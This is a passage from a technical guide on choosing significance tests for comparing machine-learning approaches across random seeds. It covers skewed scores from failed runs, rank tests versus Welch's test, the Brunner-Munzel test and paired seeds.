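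The scores on the three language tasks look closer to normal. Knopov and Shvai applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the scores come from a normal distribution, and all three p-values were at least 0.13. This is weak evidence of normality, because 25 runs give little information about the tails. The skewness of 25 normal scores has a standard error of 0.46, so the skewness of −0.83 on RTE could be due to chance or to a distribution with a long lower tail. The spread is also 29 times as large on RTE as on MNLI, although the training recipe was the same. Knopov and Shvai link the wide spread on RTE to unstable fine-tuning.

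Lower tails are common because training can fail in many ways but has a limited amount to gain from a lucky seed. In their earlier work on name taggers, Reimers and Gurevych found that some seeds led to a poor solution that did badly on new text. Ulmer and colleagues reproduce a more dramatic example from Dror and colleagues, who trained a part-of-speech tagger thousands of times with each of two optimisers:

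| Optimiser | Runs | Mean accuracy | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3,898 | 92.2% | 93.2% | 17.5% | 95.6% |
| RMSprop | 1,822 | 91.9% | 93.5% | 14.2% | 95.7% |

Adam has the higher mean, but RMSprop has the higher median. These runs varied in their settings as well as their seeds, so unsuitable settings may explain the worst scores. If a researcher fixed good settings and varied only the seed, fewer runs would probably fail.

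There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Colas and colleagues name two-peaked scores as a possible departure from normality, and Ulmer and colleagues write that rewards are usually not normal, but neither paper measures how often two peaks occur. The two-peaked distribution in Colas and colleagues' guide is a modelling choice, and their only direct evidence is the 42 runs in the 2018 tutorial.

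### How the t-test performs on non-normal scores

Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured the false-positive rate of Student's t-test on strongly skewed data. They drew two samples of equal size from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. At a nominal level of 5%, the test rejected 4.5% of the time with ten values per sample and 4.7% to 4.8% of the time with 20 to 50. Because the samples were equal in size, Welch's test would have rejected no more often.

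Frumento (2023), in *Against normality testing*, used samples of as few as five values from six distributions. In one distribution, nine values in ten come from a normal distribution and the tenth comes from a cluster 7.5 standard deviations away. This resembles training in which some runs fail, except that the tail points the other way. The false positive rate of Student's t-test stayed close to 5% in most settings and fell to 3% or 4% when very small samples came from a skewed distribution.

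Knopov and Shvai ran a simulation designed for training runs. They drew seed effects from either an exponential distribution or a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric but has very heavy tails. They used 2, 3, 5 or 12 runs per approach and repeated each setting 2,000 times. When the true difference was exactly at the margin, their equivalence test wrongly declared the approaches equivalent in at most 5.3% of cases.

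This result is less reassuring than it looks, because an equivalence test with very few runs seldom succeeds at all. In these simulations, the confidence interval typically fits inside the margin only with 12 runs per approach, or with five at the smaller of the two spreads. At that smaller spread, nearly normal noise from the test items also makes up about a third of the variance, which reduces the skewness of the exponential scores from 2 to about 1.1. The simulations by Frumento and by Rochon and colleagues are better evidence for the ordinary two-sided test.

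In all three studies, both samples came from distributions of the same shape, so the skew cancelled in the difference between means. The studies support using Welch's test on skewed scores when both approaches have similar tails. They do not cover cases where only one approach has failed runs and the skew no longer cancels.

### Testing for normality before choosing a test

Many researchers first apply a normality test such as Shapiro-Wilk, then use a t-test if the scores pass and a rank test if they fail. However, the normality test has little power when there are few runs.

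Frumento applied the Shapiro-Wilk test to 292 variables from datasets that come with the statistical software R to show the effect of sample size. The test rejected normality for 24% of the variables with up to 30 observations, 72% of those with more than 50, and all 14 with more than 250. Frumento argues that practically no real variable is exactly normal, so the result mostly reflects sample size. The test therefore tends to reject normality in large samples, where non-normality matters least, and to miss non-normality in small ones.

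A normality test on five or ten training runs can easily miss non-normality caused by occasional failures. Suppose one run in twenty fails and the others have normal scores. Five runs contain no failure 77% of the time, and a test at the 5% level rejects only 5% of those samples. Even if the test rejected every sample with a failure, it would reject only about 26% of samples overall. With ten runs, the limit is 43%. No normality test at this level can do better, because samples without a failure are just samples from a normal distribution.

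Choosing a test using the same data it will analyse causes another problem. Rochon and colleagues drew pairs of exponential samples and applied the Shapiro-Wilk test to each sample at the 5% level. If it rejected normality for neither sample, they ran Student's t-test, and otherwise the rank-sum test. The table gives the false-positive rates at a nominal 5% level.

| Values per sample | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
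|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test, no normality test beforehand | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| t-test, only pairs that passed | 7.9% | 12.7% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Whole two-stage procedure | 5.3% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Among the pairs that passed, the t-test did much worse than without any screening. Exponential samples that look normal are not representative of the distribution they come from. Similarly, ten training runs are most likely to pass when they contain no failures, and their standard deviation then understates the true spread. Checking an assumption and continuing only if the data pass can make the assumption false for the data that remain. Hennig calls this the "goodness-of-fit paradox" in a contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019).

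Still, the whole procedure's false-positive rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% across all the distributions, sample sizes and thresholds that Rochon and colleagues tried. In large samples, where the distortion is greatest, exponential data almost never pass the normality test, so the t-test is rarely used. In small samples they pass more often, but the distortion is milder. Rochon and colleagues consider preliminary testing formally incorrect, but conclude that it did little harm in these cases and was at worst unnecessary. Their smallest samples had ten values, twice the number of runs in many machine-learning comparisons.

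In Frumento's simulations, the two-stage rule sometimes had more power and sometimes less than always using one test. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) describes a more favourable result. If some datasets meet the assumption and others do not, a combined procedure can have more power than either test used every time, at least for some proportions of the two kinds. The same paper notes that many statisticians still advise against such checks, including Fay and Proschan, who reject using them to choose between the t-test and the rank-sum test.

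The stronger objection is that, under the two-stage rule, a single unusual run can change what the result means by switching the comparison from average scores to the ordering of scores. Frumento advises researchers who want to compare means to use a t-test without further checks. Researchers can learn more about the shape of the distribution from earlier runs of the same pipeline than from the few runs they are about to test.

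### The case for rank tests as the default

A researcher could avoid the problem by always using the exact rank-sum test. When the two approaches are identical, the test's guaranteed false-positive rate holds no matter how many runs fail.

Rank tests also limit the influence of extreme scores. In the example with six runs per approach, suppose A's last run had failed and scored 60 instead of 91.34. A's average would fall from 0.44 points above B's to 4.8 points below it, and Welch's p-value would rise from 0.012 to 0.40. The rank-sum test's p-value would rise from 0.026 to 0.24, and A would still score higher in 26 of the 36 pairwise comparisons. The rank-sum test would give the same result if the failed run had scored 90 or 0.

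This resistance can greatly increase power. Frumento shifted one of two samples of 25 values by half a standard deviation. With normal data, Student's test detected the shift in 41% of simulations and the rank-sum test in 39%. When one value in ten came from a distant cluster, Student's test detected it in 43% and the rank-sum test in 90%. The distant values raise the overall standard deviation to about 2.5 times that of the main cluster, so the shift is large compared with the scatter of most values. The t-test still measures the shift against the inflated overall spread, whereas the rank-sum test uses only the order of the values, not how far away the distant ones are. Frumento recommends rank tests unless the samples are extremely small (fewer than about ten values each) or the data are fairly symmetric with short tails and no outliers.

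But the advantage depends on how the approaches differ. Rochon and colleagues compared two exponential distributions, one with half the mean and half the spread of the other. With 30 values per sample, the t-test detected the difference in 72% of simulations and the rank-sum test in 61%, even though the data were strongly skewed. A change that makes training both better and more consistent may resemble this case more than a shift in the mean alone.

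A rank test's resistance to outliers is a disadvantage when the outliers matter. If a failed run wastes a week of computing time, a researcher may care about the low scores that a rank test gives little weight. Knopov and Shvai advise inspecting the individual scores for failures and treating the failure rate as a quantity of interest in itself.

### What the signed-rank test assumes instead

The signed-rank test assumes that differences within pairs are distributed symmetrically, not that scores are normal. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) point out in *Time for a Change* that the test is miscalibrated without this symmetry. Strictly, a researcher would have to test for symmetry first, but Benavoli and colleagues call this cumbersome and follow the common practice of skipping it. A symmetry test would have the same weaknesses as a normality test.

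Score differences can be quite asymmetric. Benavoli and colleagues compared two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it, on 54 datasets. Naive Bayes was behind by 1.9 points on average but by only 0.7 points on the median dataset, because a few datasets had gaps of 10 points or more. When differences are this asymmetric, their mean and median differ, and the signed-rank test does not isolate either one.

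Suppose A beats B by about 1 point in nine pairs out of ten and loses by about 9 points in the tenth. The mean difference is zero, but the signed-rank test rejects in 53% of experiments with six pairs, 68% with 20 pairs and 98% with 50. It rejects because A wins most pairs, which can happen without A having a higher mean. With 50 pairs, a researcher who treats rejection as evidence of a higher mean would therefore almost always reach the wrong conclusion.

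Because of this danger, Urbano recommends that researchers stop using the signed-rank test to compare search engines. In those comparisons, each pair consists of two systems' scores on the same search topic, and the differences need not be symmetrically distributed. The t-test on these differences improves with more topics, because the distribution of the average difference gets closer to normal. Adding topics does not fix the signed-rank test, because it does not make the distribution of the individual differences more symmetric.

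The warning applies less strongly to independent training runs. If the two approaches' score distributions have the same shape and spread, the skew cancels in the differences. If only one approach has a long lower tail, the differences are skewed, and the signed-rank test can reject even when the means are equal. More runs then make a false claim about the means more likely.

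## When the approaches differ but neither is better on average

Two different approaches can have the same mean score even though one sometimes fails or varies more between seeds. In such cases, a test can reject much more often than it does in comparisons of an approach with itself, where all three null hypotheses are true and the test rejects 5% of the time. The rates near 5% that Reimers and Gurevych measured on their taggers do not cover these cases. Whether a rejection is an error here depends on the null hypothesis, which differs among the three tests.

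### Three null hypotheses

Let *X* be the score of a random run of approach A, and *Y* the score of a random run of approach B.

- Welch's test has the null hypothesis that the means are equal, E(*X*) = E(*Y*). The spreads and shapes may differ.
- The rank-sum test has the null hypothesis that *X* and *Y* have the same distribution.
- The signed-rank test has the null hypothesis that the differences *X* − *Y* are distributed symmetrically around zero.

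The last two hypotheses can be false in many ways, and the tests do not detect all of them equally well. The rank-sum statistic *U*, divided by the number of pairings, estimates the probability that A beats B, with a tie counted as half a win:

$$\theta = P(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y).$$

If θ differs from one half, the rank-sum test will almost certainly reject once there are enough runs. If θ equals one half but the distributions differ, more runs do not make rejection certain, and the rejection rate settles at a value that may be above or below 5%.

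The signed-rank statistic, as Benavoli and colleagues write it, counts the pairs of differences whose sum is positive, including each difference paired with itself. For independent runs, this mostly measures how often the average of two runs of A beats the average of two runs of B.

If two score distributions differ only by a shift, all these criteria agree. Moving A's distribution up by half a point raises its mean by half a point, makes θ larger than one half and centres the differences on half a point. The criteria can disagree if the distributions differ in shape or spread.

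### Rank tests do not compare medians

Reimers and Gurevych define one approach as superior if it produces the better model with probability above one half, which fits the rank-sum test well. They add that this definition compares the medians of the two distributions. Colas and colleagues also describe the rank-sum test as a comparison of medians. Both descriptions are correct when the two distributions differ only by a shift, but not in general.

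*Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives a counterexample. Two distributions each have half their probability between 0 and 1 and half between 1 and 2, so both medians are 1. Within each half, values from the first distribution are concentrated near the lower end and values from the second near the upper end. If we draw one value at random from each distribution and they fall in different halves, either is equally likely to be larger. If they fall in the same half, the value from the second distribution is larger 96% of the time. Overall, the value from the second distribution is larger in 73% of pairs, so with enough data a rank-sum test would almost always reject even though the medians are equal.

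Reimers and Gurevych's definition also needs a small correction for tied scores, because it uses the probability that A scores *at least* as high as B. If two identical approaches tie in 10% of pairings, each has a 55% probability of doing at least as well as the other, so each would count as superior to the other. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this.

Ranking several approaches by θ can produce a cycle. In Oku's example, three approaches each produce one of three scores with equal probability: 1, 6 and 8 for the first, 2, 4 and 9 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. All three means are 5, but the second beats the first in five of nine pairings, the third beats the second in five of nine, and the first beats the third in five of nine. A series of papers could therefore each report a win over the previous approach and eventually return to the first one. Ranking by means cannot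 produce such a cycle.

### A higher mean against more wins

Take an invented case in which one approach sometimes fails. Approach A always scores about 90. Approach B scores about 91 in 80% of its runs and about 80 in the rest. The mean score of B is

$$0.8 \times 91 + 0.2 \times 80 = 88.8,$$

so A is better by 1.2 points on average, yet B wins 80% of pairings. Suppose that scores also vary by a small normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 runs of each approach, Welch's test finds A significantly better in 81% of experiments, and the rank-sum test finds B significantly better in practically all of them. Both verdicts are correct. Real results can disagree in a similar way, as with the part-of-speech tagger that Ulmer and colleagues discuss, where one optimiser had the higher mean and the other the higher median.

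Which conclusion matters depends on whether a failed run can be discarded. Someone who trains once and has to use the result gets 90 from A and 88.8 on average from B. But B's failed runs score 80, which is easy to recognise on a development set. Someone who can discard them and retrain gets 91 from B and needs 1.25 runs on average.

When samples are small, Welch's test can also favour the approach with the lower mean, which here is B. With five runs per approach, B has no failed run in 0.8⁵ = 33% of experiments. Its five scores then lie close to 91 and A's lie close to 90, so the test gives a highly significant result in B's favour. A is significantly ahead in only 0.7% of experiments, so nearly all significant results favour B.

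### Equal means and a test that still rejects

If B's failed runs score 86 instead of 80, B's mean becomes 0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 86 = 90, the same as A's. The null hypothesis of Welch's test is then true, and a calibrated test would reject it in 5% of experiments.

The actual rate follows from the number of failed runs. Suppose *k* of B's *n* runs fail, where *k* is neither zero nor *n*. Leaving out the small noise, the lead of B's average over A's and its standard error are

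$$\text{lead} = 1 - \frac{5k}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{5}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n-1}}.$$

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, so there are about *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. With five runs per approach, the critical value is about 2.78, and the outcomes are as follows:

| Failed runs of B (of 5) | Probability | t | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | very large | rejects, B ahead |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0 | does not reject |
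| 2 | 20.5% | −0.8 | does not reject |
| 3 | 5.1% | −1.6 | does not reject |
| 4 | 0.6% | −3.0 | rejects, A ahead |
| 5 | 0.03% | very large, negative | rejects, A ahead |

The rejections add up to 33%, and almost all come from samples that contain no failed run. Such a sample overstates B's mean by a full point and misses nearly all of B's spread, so the standard error is too small to reflect the error in the mean.

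With ten runs, B has no failures in 10.7% of experiments, and the total rejection rate is 11%. With twenty runs, B has no failures in only 1.2% of experiments, but the test also rejects when B fails once. B's average is then 0.75 points ahead with a standard error of 0.25, which gives a t of 3. Exactly one failure occurs in 5.8% of experiments. Samples with nine or more failures add another 1%, for a total of 8%.

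The same calculation works for the rank tests, because every failed run ranks below all of A's runs and every other run of B ranks above them:

| Runs per approach | Welch | Rank-sum | Signed-rank, arbitrary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% | cannot reject |
| 10 | 11% | 68% | 11% |
| 20 | 8% | 91% | 21% |
| 50 | 6% | over 99% | 44% |

As the number of runs grows, the rejection rate of Welch's test approaches 5%, because its null hypothesis of equal means is true. The rank-sum test's rejection rate approaches 100%, because B wins 80% of pairings. The signed-rank test's rate also approaches 100%, but more slowly, because the average of two runs of B beats the average of two runs of A only when neither run of B fails, which happens 64% of the time. A researcher who takes a rank-test rejection to mean that B has a higher mean would be wrong more often with fifty runs than with ten.

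Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, which helps when the false positive rate is only slightly too high. In this example, with five runs, the rate would stay at about 33%, because a sample without failures gives a t of around 16, which is still significant at 0.01. A record of how often each approach failed in earlier experiments would be more useful.

### Unequal spread

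Failed runs skew B's distribution, but unequal spread can distort the results of the rank-sum test even when both distributions are symmetric. In simulations for their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues gave one algorithm twice the standard deviation of the other. This made little difference to any test when both distributions were normal, but with two-peaked distributions the rank-sum test rejected the null hypothesis in more than 10% of comparisons, regardless of the number of runs.

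A simple version of this case shows why. Let A always score about 90, and let B score about 88 or 92 with equal probability, again with a little normal noise. The means are equal, and each approach wins half of all pairings. The rank-sum test assumes a particular variance for its estimate of θ, and Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, set out why that variance is correct only for identical distributions. With *n* runs per approach and no ties, the true variance is

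$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{(n-1)(v_A+v_B)+\theta(1-\theta)}{n^2}.$$

Here *v*<sub>A</sub> measures how much A's runs differ in their chance of beating a random run of B, and *v*<sub>B</sub> is the same quantity for B's runs. If the two distributions are identical, *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are both 1/12, and the variance is close to 1/(6*n*). In the example, every run of A has a one-half chance of beating a random run of B, so *v*<sub>A</sub> is zero. Each run of B is either certain to win or certain to lose, so *v*<sub>B</sub> is 1/4 and the variance is close to 1/(4*n*).

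The true standard deviation is therefore √1.5 = 1.22 times the value assumed in the test. The critical value of 1.96 corresponds to only 1.60 true standard deviations, so chance alone produces a significant result 11% of the time. With equal numbers of runs and θ at one half, the variance cannot be larger than in this example, so 11% is the highest possible false positive rate for large samples. The two-peaked distributions of Colas and colleagues come close to this rate because most of the narrower distribution lies between the peaks of the wider one.

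| Runs per approach | Rank-sum | Welch | Signed-rank, arbitrary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 6.3% | cannot reject |
| 10 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 11.5% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

The signed-rank test keeps its guarantee here. If *X* is symmetric around a centre *c*, then *X* − *c* has the same distribution as *c* − *X*, and likewise for *Y*. For independent runs,

$$X - Y = (X-c)-(Y-c) \quad\text{has the same distribution as}\quad (c-X)-(c-Y) = -(X-Y).$$

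When both approaches' scores are distributed symmetrically around the same mean, the differences between randomly paired runs are symmetric around zero, even if the spreads differ. An exact signed-rank test on those differences therefore keeps its false positive rate at or below the nominal level. This is an advantage over the rank-sum test, although the result still depends on an arbitrary pairing. The signed-rank test loses this guarantee when the distributions are skewed, unless they have the same shape and spread.

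The extra rejections of the rank-sum test are not errors under its strict null hypothesis, because the distributions do differ. But hardly anyone runs the test just to learn that two distributions differ in some unspecified way. A researcher who concludes from a rejection that the leading approach usually wins, or has the higher mean or median, is wrong every time in this example.

The excess is smaller for normally distributed scores, unless the numbers of runs also differ. Nowak and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments for each combination of sample size and spread, always with equal means. The last column gives the rates for the Brunner-Munzel test, which estimates the variance of θ from the data.

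| Runs of A (SD 1) | Runs of B | SD of B | Rank-sum | Brunner-Munzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 75 | 15 | 3 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 75 | 3 | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Like Student's t-test, the rank-sum test rejects too often when the steadier approach has more runs and too rarely when the noisier one does, and adding more runs to both does not fix this. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* reports that, in simulated clinical trials with normal data, unequal spread pushed the rank-sum test's false-positive rate above its nominal level at every sample size, even when the groups were the same size.

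### A skewed distribution against a symmetric one

In the guide, the rank-sum test had its highest false-positive rates when Colas and colleagues compared a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a normal or two-peaked one. These rates rose with the number of runs. But Colas and colleagues set the medians equal for the rank tests and the means equal for the others, and equal medians do not guarantee that θ is one half.

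If a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 is rescaled to have the same median and standard deviation as a normal distribution, a random value from the log-normal exceeds one from the normal about 56% of the time. The rank-sum test should detect this difference in roughly a tenth of experiments with 20 runs per side and a third with 100. The detection rate rises because the sampling error of θ shrinks with more runs, until a small departure from one half becomes significant. Colas and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the growing number of scores in the long tail, all of which rank above the other algorithm's scores, but the share of such scores stays the same.

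Most of these "false positives" therefore correctly detect that one approach is more likely to win. They would mislead only a researcher who thought the test compared medians or means. This does not explain the excess false positives for two-peaked distributions with unequal spread, because there neither approach wins more often.

The choice of which centre to align also affects the results for two skewed distributions. When Colas and colleagues compared two log-normals with equal medians, one with twice the spread, the rank-sum test stayed at or below 5% with more than ten runs. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, used skewed distributions with equal means instead, and standard deviations that differed by 5% to 50%. Averaged over all the settings, the rejection rates were:

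| Values per group | Gamma: Welch | Gamma: rank-sum | Log-normal: Welch | Log-normal: rank-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 25 | 4.7% | 18.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 28.9% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 74.7% | 5.0% | 54.3% |

In one setting, two strongly skewed gamma distributions had equal means and equal skewness, but their standard deviations differed by 10%, which is barely visible in a plot. With 1,000 values per group, the rank-sum test rejected in 99% of experiments and Welch's test in 5.1%. Fagerland interprets the 99% as power to detect a θ of 56%. He describes the medians as equal too, but because the spreads differ, the medians must also differ slightly, here by about 0.04 standard deviations. He also suspects that some researchers choose whichever test gives the smaller p-value, which for large skewed samples is usually the rank-sum test.

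Welch's test did well in Fagerland's simulations because both groups had the same skewness and fairly similar spreads, so most of the skew cancelled. In the guide, its false-positive rate was near 10%, even with large samples, when one distribution was normal and the other was skewed with twice the spread. The cause is the same as with failed runs, except that the tail is on the high side. Many samples miss the rare high scores, so their average and standard error are both too low. For two log-normals of unequal spread, the false-positive rate for tests of the mean was about 7% with up to 50 runs.

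In the guide's one comparison based on real training runs, Colas and colleagues shifted the scores of their two reinforcement-learning algorithms to the same centre and drew samples from them. The scores' standard deviations differed by 15%. Only the t-test on ranks showed a small increase in false positives; the other tests showed none. The large errors come from invented distributions, and it is unknown how often two real approaches differ in shape as much as those do.

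### The signed-rank test and mean differences

The largest trial of the signed-rank test comes from search engine evaluation, where researchers pair two systems' scores by search topic. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) fitted models to the results of real systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each model describes how a system's scores are distributed over topics and how two systems' scores on the same topic depend on each other. To make the null hypothesis true, they gave both systems the same score distribution but kept the fitted dependence. They then simulated scores on new topics about 1.7 million times for each combination of quality measure and number of topics.

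The paired t-test's rejection rate stayed very close to the nominal level with 25, 50 and 100 topics. The signed-rank test rejected too often on most measures, and the excess grew with the number of topics. Its rejection rate was closer to the nominal level for the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, where the differences were nearly symmetric.

Two systems with identical score distributions can have asymmetric differences if their scores are dependent. For example, one system might beat the other narrowly on most topics and lose badly on a few, while both have the same set of scores in a different order. Independent runs of identical approaches always have symmetric differences, so the study has little bearing on arbitrary pairs of such runs. Its warning applies to naturally paired scores and to approaches whose distributions differ in skew.

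Urbano and colleagues argue that errors about means matter for the signed-rank test even if it is taken to concern medians, because the test assumes symmetry, under which the mean and the median coincide. They say this is why researchers treat it as a substitute for the t-test. In his 2026 paper, Urbano adds that search data are usually asymmetric, so the test in effect becomes a test of symmetry. He also notes that correcting for multiple comparisons cannot repair a miscalibrated test.

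*Testing the Tests* (2021) also simulated search systems to control whether the null hypothesis was true, but it reached the opposite conclusion and recommended the Wilcoxon test as the most reliable choice for comparing them. The studies may disagree because they construct equally good systems differently, since the signed-rank test is exact when the simulated differences are symmetric but can fail badly when they are not. The results of Urbano and colleagues are more relevant to a claim about mean scores, because that study fixed the means directly and let the differences take the shape found in real data.

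They also counted significant results that favoured the worse system. With 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 in average precision, a standard measure of search quality, the t-test was significant in 9.5% of simulations, and 7.3% of those significant results favoured the worse system. A two-sided test can correctly reject equality and still lead a researcher to pick the worse system, most often when the true difference is small compared with the noise.

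### The Brunner-Munzel test

A researcher who wants to know which approach wins more often needs a test of the null hypothesis θ = ½ that does not assume identical distributions. Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel published one in 2000. Oku writes that it is to the rank-sum test what Welch's test is to Student's, because it allows the distributions to differ in variance and shape. SciPy provides it as `brunnermunzel`.

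The calculation starts by counting, for each run, how many runs of the other approach it beats. For the twelve scores from the earlier example with six runs per approach, the counts are:

- A: 6, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6
- B: 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0

A's counts add up to 32 of 36 pairings, so the estimate of θ is 0.889. The sample variances of the two lists are 0.667 and 1.467. If we call them *s*<sub>A</sub>² and *s*<sub>B</sub>², the standard error of the estimate is

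$$s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A n_B^2}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_A^2 n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.667+1.467}{216}} = 0.099.$$

The test statistic is (0.889 − 0.5)/0.099 = 3.91. A formula like Welch's gives 8.8 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.004.

That is much lower than the 0.026 from the rank-sum test or the 0.012 from Welch's test, and it is suspect with six runs per approach. When one approach happens to win nearly every pairing, the counts within each list hardly vary, so the standard error is too small. If one approach wins every pairing, the standard error is zero and the software must substitute a small positive value. With three runs per side, the substitute that Oku describes still leads to rejection. One of two identical approaches wins every pairing 10% of the time at that sample size, so the test's false-positive rate is at least 10%.

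For groups of fewer than about ten runs, Oku repeats a recommendation to use a permutation version of the Brunner-Munzel test. It computes the test statistic for every way of splitting the pooled scores into two groups and counts how many splits give a value at least as extreme as the observed one. For the twelve scores, 20 of the 924 splits meet that condition, so the p-value is 0.022, close to that of the rank-sum test. If the two distributions are identical, the permutation version has the same guarantee as the rank-sum test. If they differ, the guarantee holds only approximately. With a threefold difference in standard deviation, Nowak and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 5.5% for seven runs per side and 6.4% for ten steady runs against seven noisy ones. They also obtained good results without permutations by lowering the degrees of freedom, as if each group had two fewer runs.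 The Brunner-Munzel rates in the table above use that adjustment.

In the example with A near 90 and B at 88 or 92, the standard Brunner-Munzel test rejects in 2.1% of experiments with ten runs per approach and 4.1% with twenty, compared with 10.9% and 11.5% for the rank-sum test. The C² test, a newer alternative for larger samples, uses a better estimate of the variance. According to Oku, it outperforms the Brunner-Munzel test when both groups have at least 15 values, and its developers advise against using it when either group has fewer.

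The Brunner-Munzel test also gives a confidence interval for θ, which measures the size of an advantage better than a p-value does. The simplest interval for the twelve scores runs from 0.66 to 1.11, although a probability cannot exceed 1. An interval computed on the log-odds scale runs from 0.53 to 0.98, so A might win anywhere from just over half of all pairings to nearly all of them.

The Brunner-Munzel test is also useful for benchmarks that allow only a few different scores. *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables* compared several tests on medical outcomes. For a scale of 0, 1 and 2, it recommends the Brunner-Munzel test in general but Welch's test for small samples, because the Brunner-Munzel test did poorly with ten values per group.

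The Brunner-Munzel test still does not compare means. In the example where B fails in a fifth of its runs and both approaches average 90, B comes out significantly ahead on this test in 80% of experiments with twenty runs per approach. That result is no more useful than the rank-sum test's for a claim about average scores.

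## Runs that share a seed, a checkpoint or training data

Welch's test and the rank-sum test require independent runs, but researchers often train both approaches with the same list of seeds, fine-tune one pretrained model many times, or draw overlapping training sets from one dataset. Sharing a seed, checkpoint or training data between runs of different approaches can make the comparison more precise, but sharing them among runs of the same approach usually makes the p-value too small.

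### When a shared seed makes a real pair

Two runs form a real pair if something they share tends to move both scores in the same direction. A shared seed can do this when it fixes the same things for both approaches, such as the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the train-test split. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends drawing a new seed for each pair and using it for both approaches.

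Using the same seed in both scripts does not guarantee that the runs share anything. Many scripts draw all their random numbers from a single generator. If approach B has one more layer than A, it draws more numbers for its initial weights, which changes every later draw, including those that set the data order. A separate generator for each source of randomness prevents this, but architectures with different layers still have no matching initial weights to share. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore say that pairing the initialisation may make no sense when architectures differ, though the approaches can still share data splits and data order.

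### What correlation does to the unpaired tests

Let *r* be the correlation between the scores of A and B within a pair. The gap between two averages of *n* runs then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}-\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

Welch's standard error leaves out the last term. If both approaches have the same standard deviation, the true variance is 1 − *r* times the variance that the test assumes. In large samples, t therefore has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*) instead of 1 under the null hypothesis, and the false-positive rate at a nominal 5% is

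$$2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)\right],$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of t | False-positive rate of Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.22 | 11.0% |
| −0.25 | 1.12 | 8.0% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.01% |

Welch's test is conservative when the two approaches' scores are positively correlated, so it misses differences that a paired test would find, and it rejects too often when they are negatively correlated. The effect is similar in small samples. With five normally distributed scores per approach, Student's test has a false-positive rate of 1.4% at *r* = 0.5 and 10.3% at *r* = −0.5, and Welch's rates are no higher.

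Pairing affects the rank-sum test in nearly the same way, except that the correlation between ranks replaces *r*. For normal scores with *r* = 0.5, its large-sample false-positive rate is also about 0.6%. The test's guarantee on false positives does not apply here, because pairing makes some ways of splitting the pooled scores more likely than others.

### The paired t-test and the signed-rank test

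The paired t-test works on the differences within pairs. If they have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s<sub>d</sub>*, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The spread of the differences already reflects the correlation, so the researcher does not need to know *r*. The test is valid for any *r*, positive or negative, if the pairs are independent of each other and the average difference is close to normal.

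Suppose the six runs of A and six runs of B in the earlier example had shared seeds, matched in file order. The correlation between the paired scores is 0.39. The differences average 0.438 points with a standard deviation of 0.273, so the standard error is 0.111, compared with 0.143 in Welch's test. The t statistic rises from 3.07 to 3.93 in the paired t-test, but the degrees of freedom fall from 9.9 to 5. The p-value is 0.011, almost the same as Welch's 0.012.

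Pairing therefore has a cost when there are few runs. The table shows how large *r* must be before a paired confidence interval is typically narrower than one from the same number of independent runs with equal spreads:

| Runs per approach | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation needed | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The signed-rank test is the corresponding rank test for paired runs. When the experiment determines the pairs, the p-value of 0.0625 for these six differences no longer depends on the order of runs in a results file. The test still assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically, and it still needs at least six pairs.

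Bouthillier and colleagues support pairing with the inequality σ<sub>A−B</sub> ≤ σ<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>, but the inequality holds for any two quantities, even when their correlation *r* is −1. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference only if *r* is positive, which depends on the experiment.

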